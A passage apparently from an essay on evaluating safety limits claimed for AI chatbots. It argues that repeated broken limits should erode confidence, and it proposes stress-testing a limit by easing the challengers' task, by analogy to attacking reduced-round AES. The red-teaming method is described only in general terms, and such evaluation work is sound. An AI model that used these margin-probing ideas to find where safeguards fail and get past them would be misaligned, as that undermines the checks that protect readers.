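An optimist should lose confidence if every new model broke the previous limit, so that each limit applied only to older chatbots. They should lose just as much confidence if challengers kept finding harmed readers whom no question could have identified in advance. The developer could exclude each of these readers from the class afterwards, but could not warn the next one that the guarantee didn't apply.

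Even a series of clean results would not solve the sampling problem, so the sceptic could accept a limit on average harm and still reject one for every individual. But developers can learn how close a limit is to failing by making the attacker's task easier, as cryptanalysts do when they attack 7 rounds of AES instead of 10. A developer who claims the pharmacist limit for 1,000 words could allow challengers 10,000, or let them talk to people who learned the rule a year ago and have had no reminder. If challengers still fail, the limit probably has a safety margin, but if they succeed at 1,200 words, it would be rash to rely on it at 1,000.
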